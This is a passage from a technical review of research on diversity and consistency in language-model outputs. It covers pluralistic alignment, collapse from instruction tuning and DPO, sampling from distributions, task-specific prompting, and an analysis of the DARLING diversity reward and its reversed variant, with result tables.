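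The trained models did worse than the instruction-tuned ones on general tests, and they often ignored requirements such as "in five words". Sorensen, Newman and colleagues suggest that giving the best single chat answer and matching a distribution may conflict so much that developers will need separate models for the two jobs, or a way to combine them when answering.

### Losing the ability to take another view

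A narrow range of default answers matters less if users can steer the model toward others. *Spectrum Tuning* found that instruction tuning often makes models harder to steer too. In its test, a model saw examples, such as one person's earlier survey answers, and had to predict the next one. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On ordinary knowledge and reasoning tasks with examples, it lowered accuracy in only 2 of 24 comparisons and raised it in 8. The tuned models could still use examples to draw on what they knew, but had more trouble using them to adopt a different view.

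Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, studied the loss by training models towards one side of a cultural difference, such as individual freedom against loyalty to a group. The questions concerned everyday decisions and offered one action for each side. The researchers then tested whether a model could choose either side on request, and whether it could recognise which action fitted which side. These are the averages for Llama 3.1 on questions it had not seen:

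| Measure | Before | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows both sides when asked | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |

Further training on questions that only asked which action expressed which view (last column) restored the ability to follow either side and left most of the default in place. The two kinds of question used similar wording, which may account for some of the recovery.

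The fall to 0.9% overstates the loss in ordinary conversation. When the models answered in their own words, a judge rated how well they argued for the side that training opposed, on a scale where 4 is neutral and 7 is full support. The average fell only from 6.28 to 5.12. These models also received a much more one-sided training signal than a commercial assistant would.

After DPO training, GPT-4.1 mini's default answers lost almost all their variety at every penalty strength. But its ability to follow both sides stayed above 80% at $\beta = 2$ and fell below 25% at $\beta = 0.05$. A model can therefore have a consistent default without losing its range, at least when the penalty is strong. Developers who measure only default answers would miss this difference in range.

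### Carrying the skill over to new questions

Jo tested whether a small, one-billion-parameter Llama model could learn to match the proportions of human answers on some survey questions and then match them on others. Jo scored the model by Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for how far apart the answers are on the scale, so confusing "top priority" with "important" counts as a smaller error than confusing it with "should not be done".

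On unseen questions, the average distance fell from 0.22 to 0.13 after training, close to the 0.12 on the training questions. Choosing the best single temperature for all questions reduced it only to 0.17. Changing the temperature cannot make a less probable answer more likely than a more probable one.

The improvement also carried over to new topics. Jo trained separate models on questions about Covid-19, politics, religion and other topics, then tested each on the remaining topics. In nearly every pairing of training and test topics, training brought the model closer to people's answers. The gains were largest when the topics were related, such as when a model trained on politics was tested on trust in institutions.

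Open-ended answers were harder to match. Jo used questions from the game show *Family Feud*, such as naming something people read besides books, and trained on a tenth of them. On unseen questions, the total variation distance fell by 0.07 to 0.67, so about two-thirds of the model's probability would still have to move to other answers to match the human spread. The share of questions where none of the model's answers matched a human one fell from about 30% to about 20%.

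The side effects were hard to predict. Training on survey questions lowered accuracy on nearly all of the MMLU exam topics that Jo shows, while training on *Family Feud* raised it. But the *Family Feud* model cut off about a third of its short stories early, and more of them were about a girl in a village. It told a wider range of jokes but consistently left out the punchline. Its training answers were all very short, which probably taught it to stop too soon. Training a model to match how people answer one kind of question can evidently reduce variety or quality on another.

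### Describing a distribution without sampling from it

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to choose A with a probability of 70% and B with 30%. In 200 separate calls, it chose A every time. Asked to describe the distribution, it gave the right figures. The table shows the average total variation distance from the target for five tasks of this kind and for 100 survey questions:

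| Task | Sampling one answer per call | Describing all the proportions |
|---|---|---|
| Distributions stated in the prompt | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| US survey questions | 0.46 | 0.22 |

The second row is more convincing evidence of knowledge than the first, because the survey questions didn't include the proportions. In the first row, the model only had to repeat proportions from the prompt. For the sampled answers, the researchers gave the model descriptions of 100 people and asked it to answer as each of them. When they repeated the same description and question 50 times, the answer never changed in 57% of cases. A description with only six traits fits many people who would disagree with each other, even if any one of them might well be that consistent.

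Raising the temperature does little to restore the spread of answers. On some tasks, GPT-4o scored its top answer so far above the second that recovering a 70/30 split would have required a temperature of about 17, and the service allows at most 2. GPT-4o is an old model, but five other families of tuned models also strongly favoured particular numbers when asked for random ones.

The failure grew during post-training. In Olmo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, the average distance was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. Pretraining another model further on code and other text did not increase the distance. Jang and colleagues suggest rewarding groups of samples instead of single answers, but they didn't test this.

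They did reduce the survey error from 0.46 to 0.36 by shuffling the answer options and rewording the question on each call. This relies on the same sensitivity to wording that makes factual answers unreliable, so training a model to answer paraphrases consistently could remove the benefit. A more dependable workaround is to ask the model for probabilities, as Verbalized Sampling does, and use ordinary software to sample from them.

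### Whether a model should copy a population

A model trained to match the spread of human answers also reproduces human errors. If 30% of a population thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a perfectly matched model gives that answer 30% of the time. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* raises the same problem for harmful opinions, since the model would express the common ones more often. It also warns that randomness is undesirable where a model's behavior needs tight control.

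Even when no answer is wrong, one drawn at random may not help the person asking. Someone who asks about education spending to help them decide what they think would have a 4% chance of hearing only that it should not increase, without being told that few people agree. A balanced summary would be more helpful. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to present several perspectives, and cites earlier work arguing that alignment should move from distributional to Overton pluralism.

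A summary can also mislead by giving a fringe view as much space as a common one. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* suggests stating how much support each answer has. Jang and colleagues' results make this look feasible, though with an average error of 0.22, about a fifth of the support would be assigned to the wrong answers.

Developers also have to choose whose answers a model should copy. US and Japanese opinion were 0.26 apart, compared with 0.36 between the base version of Gemma and US opinion on the same distance measure. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that developers state which kind of pluralism they want and whose judgements define success.

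Defenders of distributional training can reply that it suits some jobs much better than others. A researcher testing a draft survey wants to see popular errors and prejudices, because real respondents will have them. For general use, *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* suggests first removing unreasonable answers and then matching the proportions of the rest. That would leave one answer to the question about Australia's capital and all four to the question about education. But the paper's definition of "reasonable" includes any answer that a significant share of people would accept, so a popular misconception could pass unless someone also checked the facts.

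Dierking and colleagues offer another reply, which is to let developers choose the target. Their method, stance-distribution matching, adds a second penalty to the usual objective, with strength $\gamma$, for moving away from a chosen mix of views $q$. If ordinary preference tuning would express view $s$ with probability $p_{\mathrm{RLHF}}(s)$, the ideal model under both penalties expresses it with probability

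$$p^*(s) \propto p_{\mathrm{RLHF}}(s)^{1-a}\, q(s)^{a}, \qquad a = \frac{\gamma}{\beta+\gamma}$$

Suppose raters split 60/40 between two views and the developer wants the model to match that split, but preference tuning alone would produce 98/2. The model expresses the majority view about 90% of the time when $\gamma$ equals $\beta$, and about 68% of the time when $\gamma$ is nine times $\beta$. Among answers that express the same view, the reward still determines which are most likely, so the model can learn to argue each side well.

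One language model decides which prompts call for a mix of views, and only those prompts receive the second penalty. Questions about dates, for example, would keep the ordinary training if this model sorted them correctly. Another model rates the view each answer expresses. In two preliminary tests, the method moved the trained model's mix of views on one cultural difference closer to the target while the trained model learned a rewarded position on another.

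The method applies the target across all the relevant prompts together, not to repeated samples of each one. A model could meet a 50/50 target by always favouring the individual on questions about work and the group on questions about family. Dierking and colleagues consider this more natural for a deployed model than giving someone a different opinion each time they ask. However, the method would not add variety for a writer who asks for ten stories from the same prompt.

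## A test on single-answer and open-ended prompts together

Stance-distribution matching relies on a language model to decide which prompts should get varied answers. Jain and colleagues use the same kind of decision for a much wider range of prompts, from factual questions to stories. They measure agreement on factual questions and variety on stories in the same models. Their paper, revised in April 2026, also includes a small training experiment that rewards agreement on some prompts and variety on others.

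### Eight kinds of task

Each category has its own definition of a meaningful difference:

| Task | Example | What should differ |
|---|---|---|
| Single correct answer | What is the largest Spanish-speaking country? | Nothing |
| Several correct answers | Name one Spanish-speaking country | The answer |
| Random choice | Roll a make-believe six-sided die | The option |
| Problem with one solution | How many divisors does 196 have? | The method, but not the result |
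| Practical or design problem | Design a room for comfort and low energy use | The solution or the method |
| Encyclopedia question | Why is Isaac Newton famous? | The factual perspective |
| Creative writing | Tell me a riddle | Elements such as plot, tone and genre |
| Advice or opinion | What is a good Mother's Day gift? | The viewpoint |

Prompts can be hard to sort this way. Even the example of a single-answer question arguably has two answers, since Mexico has the most people of any Spanish-speaking country but Argentina has the most land. The list also has no category for requests that a model should refuse, so the test doesn't measure unstable refusals.

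The researchers checked whether the definitions match what people notice by having 22 annotators each label 105 pairs of GPT-4o's answers as the same or different. Eleven were asked only whether a user would find the two answers meaningfully different. The other eleven also saw the definition for that type of task. The two groups' majority verdicts had a correlation of 0.90, so people seem to apply roughly these standards without being told to. The researchers left out maths problems because several annotators couldn't follow them.

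People agreed least about creative writing. Among annotators who weren't given the definitions, 74% of labels matched on creative pairs, compared with 99% on single-answer questions. Language models given the definitions matched people's verdicts well overall, but on creative writing their correlations ranged from 0.67 to 0.87, which is not clearly better than the 0.79 for embeddings. The models are more reliable at detecting a changed fact than at judging whether a story is new.

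In the main tests, three model judges compared every pair among five answers to a prompt. The researchers grouped answers that a judge called equivalent and counted the groups. This can understate variety, because if one story matches a second and the second matches a third, all three count as one even if the first and third have little in common.

### Naming the kind of variety wanted

In the prompting method, the model first sorts the prompt into one of the eight categories, then receives an instruction written for that category. For a single-answer question, the instruction allows small changes of wording but requires the same answer. For creative writing, it calls for changes in elements such as tone, genre, point of view and theme. In one version, a system prompt tells the model to write all five answers in a single reply. In another, the model writes one answer at a time and can see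 the earlier ones.

The researchers tested this on 344 prompts. Of the 53 single-answer questions, 50 came from SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions chosen to be hard for the best models of the time. These are the results for Claude 4 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic has since replaced several times. The general prompt asked for five different answers without naming the kind of difference. Model judges scored quality from 1 to 5 against a checklist written for each prompt:

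| Task | Distinct answers in five, ordinary sampling at temperature 1 | General system prompt | Task-specific system prompt | Quality, ordinary → task-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single correct answer | 1.28 | 1.17 | 1.08 | 3.09 → 3.26 |
| Problem with one solution | 1.04 | 1.31 | 1.85 | 4.33 → 4.17 |
| Practical or design problem | 1.40 | 4.40 | 4.86 | 4.76 → 4.03 |
| Encyclopedia question | 1.13 | 2.00 | 2.61 | 4.45 → 3.79 |
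| Creative writing | 1.47 | 3.05 | 4.20 | 4.73 → 4.60 |
| Advice or opinion | 1.25 | 3.50 | 4.32 | 4.85 → 4.24 |

Variety fell on single-answer prompts and rose on open-ended ones, as intended. The number of different creative answers nearly tripled with little loss of quality. For example, when asked whether cities should prioritise cars or public transit, GPT-4o originally gave the same pro-transit sentence three times. With the task-specific instruction, it also argued that cars should come first in cities with scattered populations.

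The loss in quality was not small for every task, although Jain and colleagues describe it as small. Quality on advice fell from 4.85 to 4.24, a drop many times larger than the standard errors, and it fell even more on practical problems and encyclopedia questions. Limited space may be part of the reason, since five answers in one reply had to share 1,024 tokens. But when Claude wrote its answers one at a time, with that limit for each, quality on advice was still only 4.38. Another possible reason is that the fourth or fifth suggestion is often worse than the first.

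Claude's agreement on single-answer questions is weak evidence of consistency across conversations, because it wrote all five answers in one reply after being told to keep them the same and only had to repeat itself. Two people asking in separate conversations would get separate samples, and this instruction can't make those agree. The result is better evidence that specifying the kind of variety wanted in a request for several answers keeps the model from changing the facts. GPT-4o's results show this more clearly, with an average of 1.94 distinct answers to single-answer questions under the general prompt and 1.00 under the task-specific one.

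Agreement also did not make GPT-4o more accurate. It got 36% of the SimpleQA questions right with ordinary sampling and 28% with the task-specific system prompt. That drop could be due to chance, but most of its perfectly consistent answers were not correct, which can also happen when training rewards agreement. The paper prints two answers, Apache Hadoop and Eclipse, to the question of which project won the 2014 ACM Software System Award, a computing prize. The winner was Mach, so giving either answer consistently would still have been wrong.

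The method can also reduce variety when a model already has plenty. When asked for "a hard question to humanity", GPT-4o gave a much wider spread of questions with the task-specific instruction, but the spread for Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash shrank by about 40%. This result comes from a single prompt and a crude measure of spread, the area the answers cover on a two-dimensional map of their embeddings.

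### Sorting prompts correctly

The commercial models sorted prompts the same way the researchers did 82% to 86% of the time, compared with 56% for Llama 3.1 8B and 46% for Mistral 7B. Jain and colleagues think sorting errors partly explain why quality fell further in the open models. Llama's score on advice, for instance, dropped from 4.50 to 3.61.

Some sorting errors are much worse than others. If a model treats a story request as a single-answer question, the user gets five similar stories. If it treats a single-answer question as having several correct answers, it is instructed to make every answer different, which it can do only by making up wrong ones.

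Claude seems to have made the more dangerous error rarely. It averaged 1.08 answers per question, with a standard error of 0.08, which would result if 52 of the 53 questions had one answer each and the other had five. The average and standard error were the same when Claude wrote its answers one at a time, so a single misclassified prompt could explain both results. But SimpleQA questions are easy to recognise as factual, and everyday questions are often less clear. When the researchers matched their eight categories to common uses of ChatGPT, "seeking information" fell under four of them.

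Some prompts need consistency and variety in the same answer. For example, a children's story set during the fall of the Berlin Wall can have different characters and a different plot each time, but the year has to stay the same. The instruction for creative writing doesn't mention factual accuracy, while the one for encyclopedia questions requires credible references but doesn't invite invention. The researchers suggest that when a prompt matches several categories, the model could follow the instruction for one of them or fall back on its usual behavior. Neither option treats the story's facts differently from its plot.

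They tried one prompt with a hidden constraint of this sort. It asked models to rephrase "The government should do more" in a few words. The task-specific method didn't widen the spread of answers, and the printed examples kept the original meaning. This is encouraging, but a short paraphrase is much easier to keep faithful than a historical story.

Another approach estimates how many answers a prompt allows instead of using categories. Yu, Jabbar and colleagues (2025), in *Generation Space Size*, treat repetitive stories and varied factual errors as the same mistake, a range of answers too narrow or too wide for the prompt. They built 9,300 pairs of prompts in which one clearly allows more answers, such as "Name a river" and "Name a river in Brazil". They tested whether various measures of a model's uncertainty or variety were higher for the broader prompt.

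The best measures were versions of EigenScore, which is high when the embeddings of sampled answers are widely spread. Depending on the model, the best version put 60% to 75% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Semantic entropy got 48% to 58% right. Larger models did not always do better, and the smallest of three Qwen3 models beat the largest on seven of the eight measures.

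Using these measures to decide when to encourage variety would be risky because they depend on how much the model's own answers vary. When a model hasn't learned a fact, its guesses may vary as much as its ideas for a story. A system that encouraged variety wherever answers varied widely would then encourage more guessing on the questions the model was least equipped to answer.

### Multiplying quality by diversity

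Jain and colleagues' training experiment builds on an existing method. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, introduced DARLING, short for Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning. It samples a group of answers to each prompt, and a classifier decides which pairs have different meanings. An answer's diversity is the share of the other answers that differ from it:

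$$d_i = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \mathbf{1}[y_i \text{ and } y_j \text{ differ}]$$

DARLING multiplies this by the answer's quality score, $q_i$, and uses the result as the reward in a version of GRPO:

$$r_i = q_i \times d_i$$

On NoveltyBench, Llama 3.1 8B gave an average of 5.28 different answers in ten before training, 2.08 after GRPO and 5.49 after DARLING. DARLING also had a higher win rate than GRPO on AlpacaEval, 55.2% against 48.7%. Before DARLING, a larger Llama model asked four times for a shop that sells leather wallets answered "Amazon" every time. Afterwards, it named Bellroy twice and Fossil and Coach once each.

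Some of the variety comes from a change to GRPO. GRPO normally divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which magnifies small, possibly meaningless differences between scores. Li, Zhang and colleagues removed the division. When they kept it, the 8-billion-parameter model gave only 3.35 different answers.

Multiplying quality by diversity works well when software can check the answers, because a wrong answer gets a quality score of 0 and so no reward for being unusual. On competition maths, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with DARLING got 26.9% of problems right on the first try and solved 61.0% within 128 tries, against 23.4% and 53.4% with GRPO. In ordinary conversations, a reward model scores the answers instead. If it scores a wrong date as highly as the right one, the rarer date gets the larger reward, even if it is the wrong one.

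### Reversing the reward for single-answer questions

Jain and colleagues modified DARLING to use GPT-4o, given the definitions for each task, instead of a classifier to decide whether answers differ. For single-answer questions, they also multiplied quality by $1-d$ to reward agreement between answers.

Suppose the model answers a question with A, A, A and B, and B is correct. Each A differs from one of the three other answers, so its $d$ is 1/3. B differs from all three, so its $d$ is 1. Suppose too that the reward model recognises B as better and scores it 0.9, while each A gets 0.6:

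| Answer | Quality | Original reward, $q \times d$ | Reversed reward, $q \times (1-d)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each A (wrong) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| B (right) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

The reversed reward makes the wrong answer more likely, even though the reward model scored the right one higher. B's reward is zero whatever its quality score, because that score is multiplied by zero. With a perfect checker, each A would get a quality score of 0, so all four rewards would be zero and the model would learn nothing. If A were right and B wrong, the same formula would work as intended. If all the sampled answers differed, $1-d$ would be zero for each, so the model would again learn nothing and the method couldn't teach it to settle on one answer.

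The reward model in this experiment, Athene-RM-8B, can give negative scores, which may have made the reversed reward encourage disagreement. Before training, Llama's answers to the single-answer test questions averaged −0.95 at a temperature of 1. If all four answers in the example scored −0.9, the reversed reward would be −0.6 for each A and 0 for B, so training would favour B, the answer that disagrees. The published formula doesn't shift the scores above zero. Unless the training code did, the reward would have encouraged disagreement whenever the scores were negative.

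### What the training did

The experiment used Llama 3.1 8B and 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers then drew five answers to each test prompt, and GPT-4o counted the distinct ones. At a temperature of 1, the averages were:

| Training | Single answer | Problem with one solution | Practical or design problem | Encyclopedia question | Creative writing | Advice or opinion |
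|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.45 | 2.42 | 2.68 | 2.00 | 2.51 | 1.78 |
| GRPO | 4.00 | 3.09 | 1.16 | 1.04 | 1.67 | 1.36 |
| DARLING | 4.26 | 2.65 | 2.52 | 2.13 | 3.53 | 1.89 |
| Modified DARLING | 3.89 | 3.47 | 4.46 | 4.00 | 4.36 | 3.32 |

GRPO did almost the opposite of what a developer would want. It made answers to single-answer questions far less consistent and creative answers more alike. Karouzos and colleagues also found that stories lost variety in the Olmo 3 models they studied. Jain and colleagues conclude that functional diversity did not collapse after preference tuning. That may be fair for their DPO runs, but after this GRPO run the model gave barely more than one kind of answer to practical problems and encyclopedia questions.

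The modified version gave the most variety on all the open-ended tasks in the table. But it did not make single-answer questions more consistent than they were before training. In the main text, Jain and colleagues write that their change lets DARLING "suppress diversity for prompts where homogenization is desired". In the caption to their chart of the results, they write that all the training methods "undesirably reduce homogenization" on single-answer questions. The tables support the caption. They give these counts of distinct answers to single-answer questions, including for a second set of training prompts called UltraFeedback:

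| Training prompts and test temperature | Before training | GRPO | DARLING | Modified DARLING |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, 0.1 | 1.08 | 2.79 | 3.47 | 2.58 |
| WildChat, 1 | 1.45 | 4.00 | 4.26 | 3.89 |
| UltraFeedback, 0.1 | 1.08 | 3.15 | 2.43 | 1.87 |
| UltraFeedback, 1 | 1.45 | 3.94 | 3.53 | 3.68 |

At a temperature of 0.1, the modified version was more consistent than the original DARLING on both sets of prompts, so the changes may have helped a little. At a temperature of 1, the differences were small and went in opposite directions. Because the researchers both changed the judge and reversed the reward, the comparison can't show which change mattered. A shortage of single-answer questions in training probably doesn't explain the limited improvement, since the UltraFeedback sample was designed to include as many of them as creative requests.

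### Whether the model was guessing

Before training, Llama got only about 3% of the SimpleQA questions right. Training therefore had almost no agreement on correct answers to reduce, so most of the change must have been among answers that were not correct. The trained models may have given more varied answers because they were guessing, but the low accuracy alone doesn't establish this.

The model gave only 1.45 distinct answers before training, when it lacked the same facts, so missing knowledge alone can't explain the increase. Training must have changed how it responded to questions it couldn't answer correctly. Perhaps it had often repeated one wrong answer or replied that it didn't know, and then learned from the reward model to give a specific name or date each time. This remains open because the paper doesn't report accuracy or quality on single-answer questions after training, or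 how often the models declined to answer.

A better test would include questions that the model usually gets right. If a model that had always said the Berlin Wall fell in 1989 sometimes said 1990 after training, the training would have done real damage. Varied guesses about which fish is named after the scientist Gloria Hollister, a SimpleQA question, would do less harm, and a user who saw them might even learn not to trust the answer. Li, Dai and Li trained models to vary their wording, which generally made errors easier to detect. Accuracy stayed roughly stable on two of their three question sets, but some versions lost accuracy on TriviaQA.

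The strength of the KL penalty also seems to matter. At a temperature of 0.5, the untrained model gave 1.19 distinct answers to single-answer questions. After GRPO on the WildChat prompts, it gave 3.55 with $\beta = 0.001$ and 2.19 with a stronger penalty of $\beta = 0.01$. A DPO run with $\beta = 0.1$ came closest to adding variety only where it is useful. Distinct answers to single-answer questions rose only to 1.43, while those to creative prompts rose from 1.91 to 2.71, without any reward for diversity. This was a single run, and values of $\beta$ aren't directly comparable between DPO and GRPO. The researchers report DARLING only at $\beta = 0.001$, so an obvious next step would be to try the reversed reward with a stronger penalty.

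The gains on open-ended prompts call for some caution because GPT-4o both supplied the diversity reward and measured the result. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) illustrates the risk with models that a Qwen judge rewarded for solving maths problems in different ways. A separate GPT judge, calibrated against human judgements, scored one of these models 1.43 for diversity and a model trained only on quality 1.79. The Qwen judge put the two much closer together, at 1.66 and 1.70. A similar bias could have inflated Jain and colleagues' results on creative writing, but it is less likely to explain the failure on single-answer questions, where GPT-4o was supposed to reward agreement.

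### Later training studies

Later work on training for variety, such as *Forty Shades of Blue*, has included tasks with right answers, but the published results are mostly about accuracy.

*CreativeInstruct* (2026) tunes a model for creativity and diversity before reinforcement learning. Here are the scores of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on two sets of maths problems:

| Starting model | MATH, before → after reinforcement learning | AMC, before → after reinforcement learning |
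|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction tuning | 37.4% → 40.9% | 43.2% → 43.8% |
| CreativeInstruct | 42.4% → 45.9% | 42.8% → 47.8% |

Tuning for variety did not lower accuracy much on either set, and it seems to have given reinforcement learning a better starting point. But an average accuracy of 45% could come from a model that is always right on 45% of the problems, or from one with a 45% chance of being right on each. Only the first would give the same answer every time. Sampling several answers to each problem and checking whether they agree would distinguish them.
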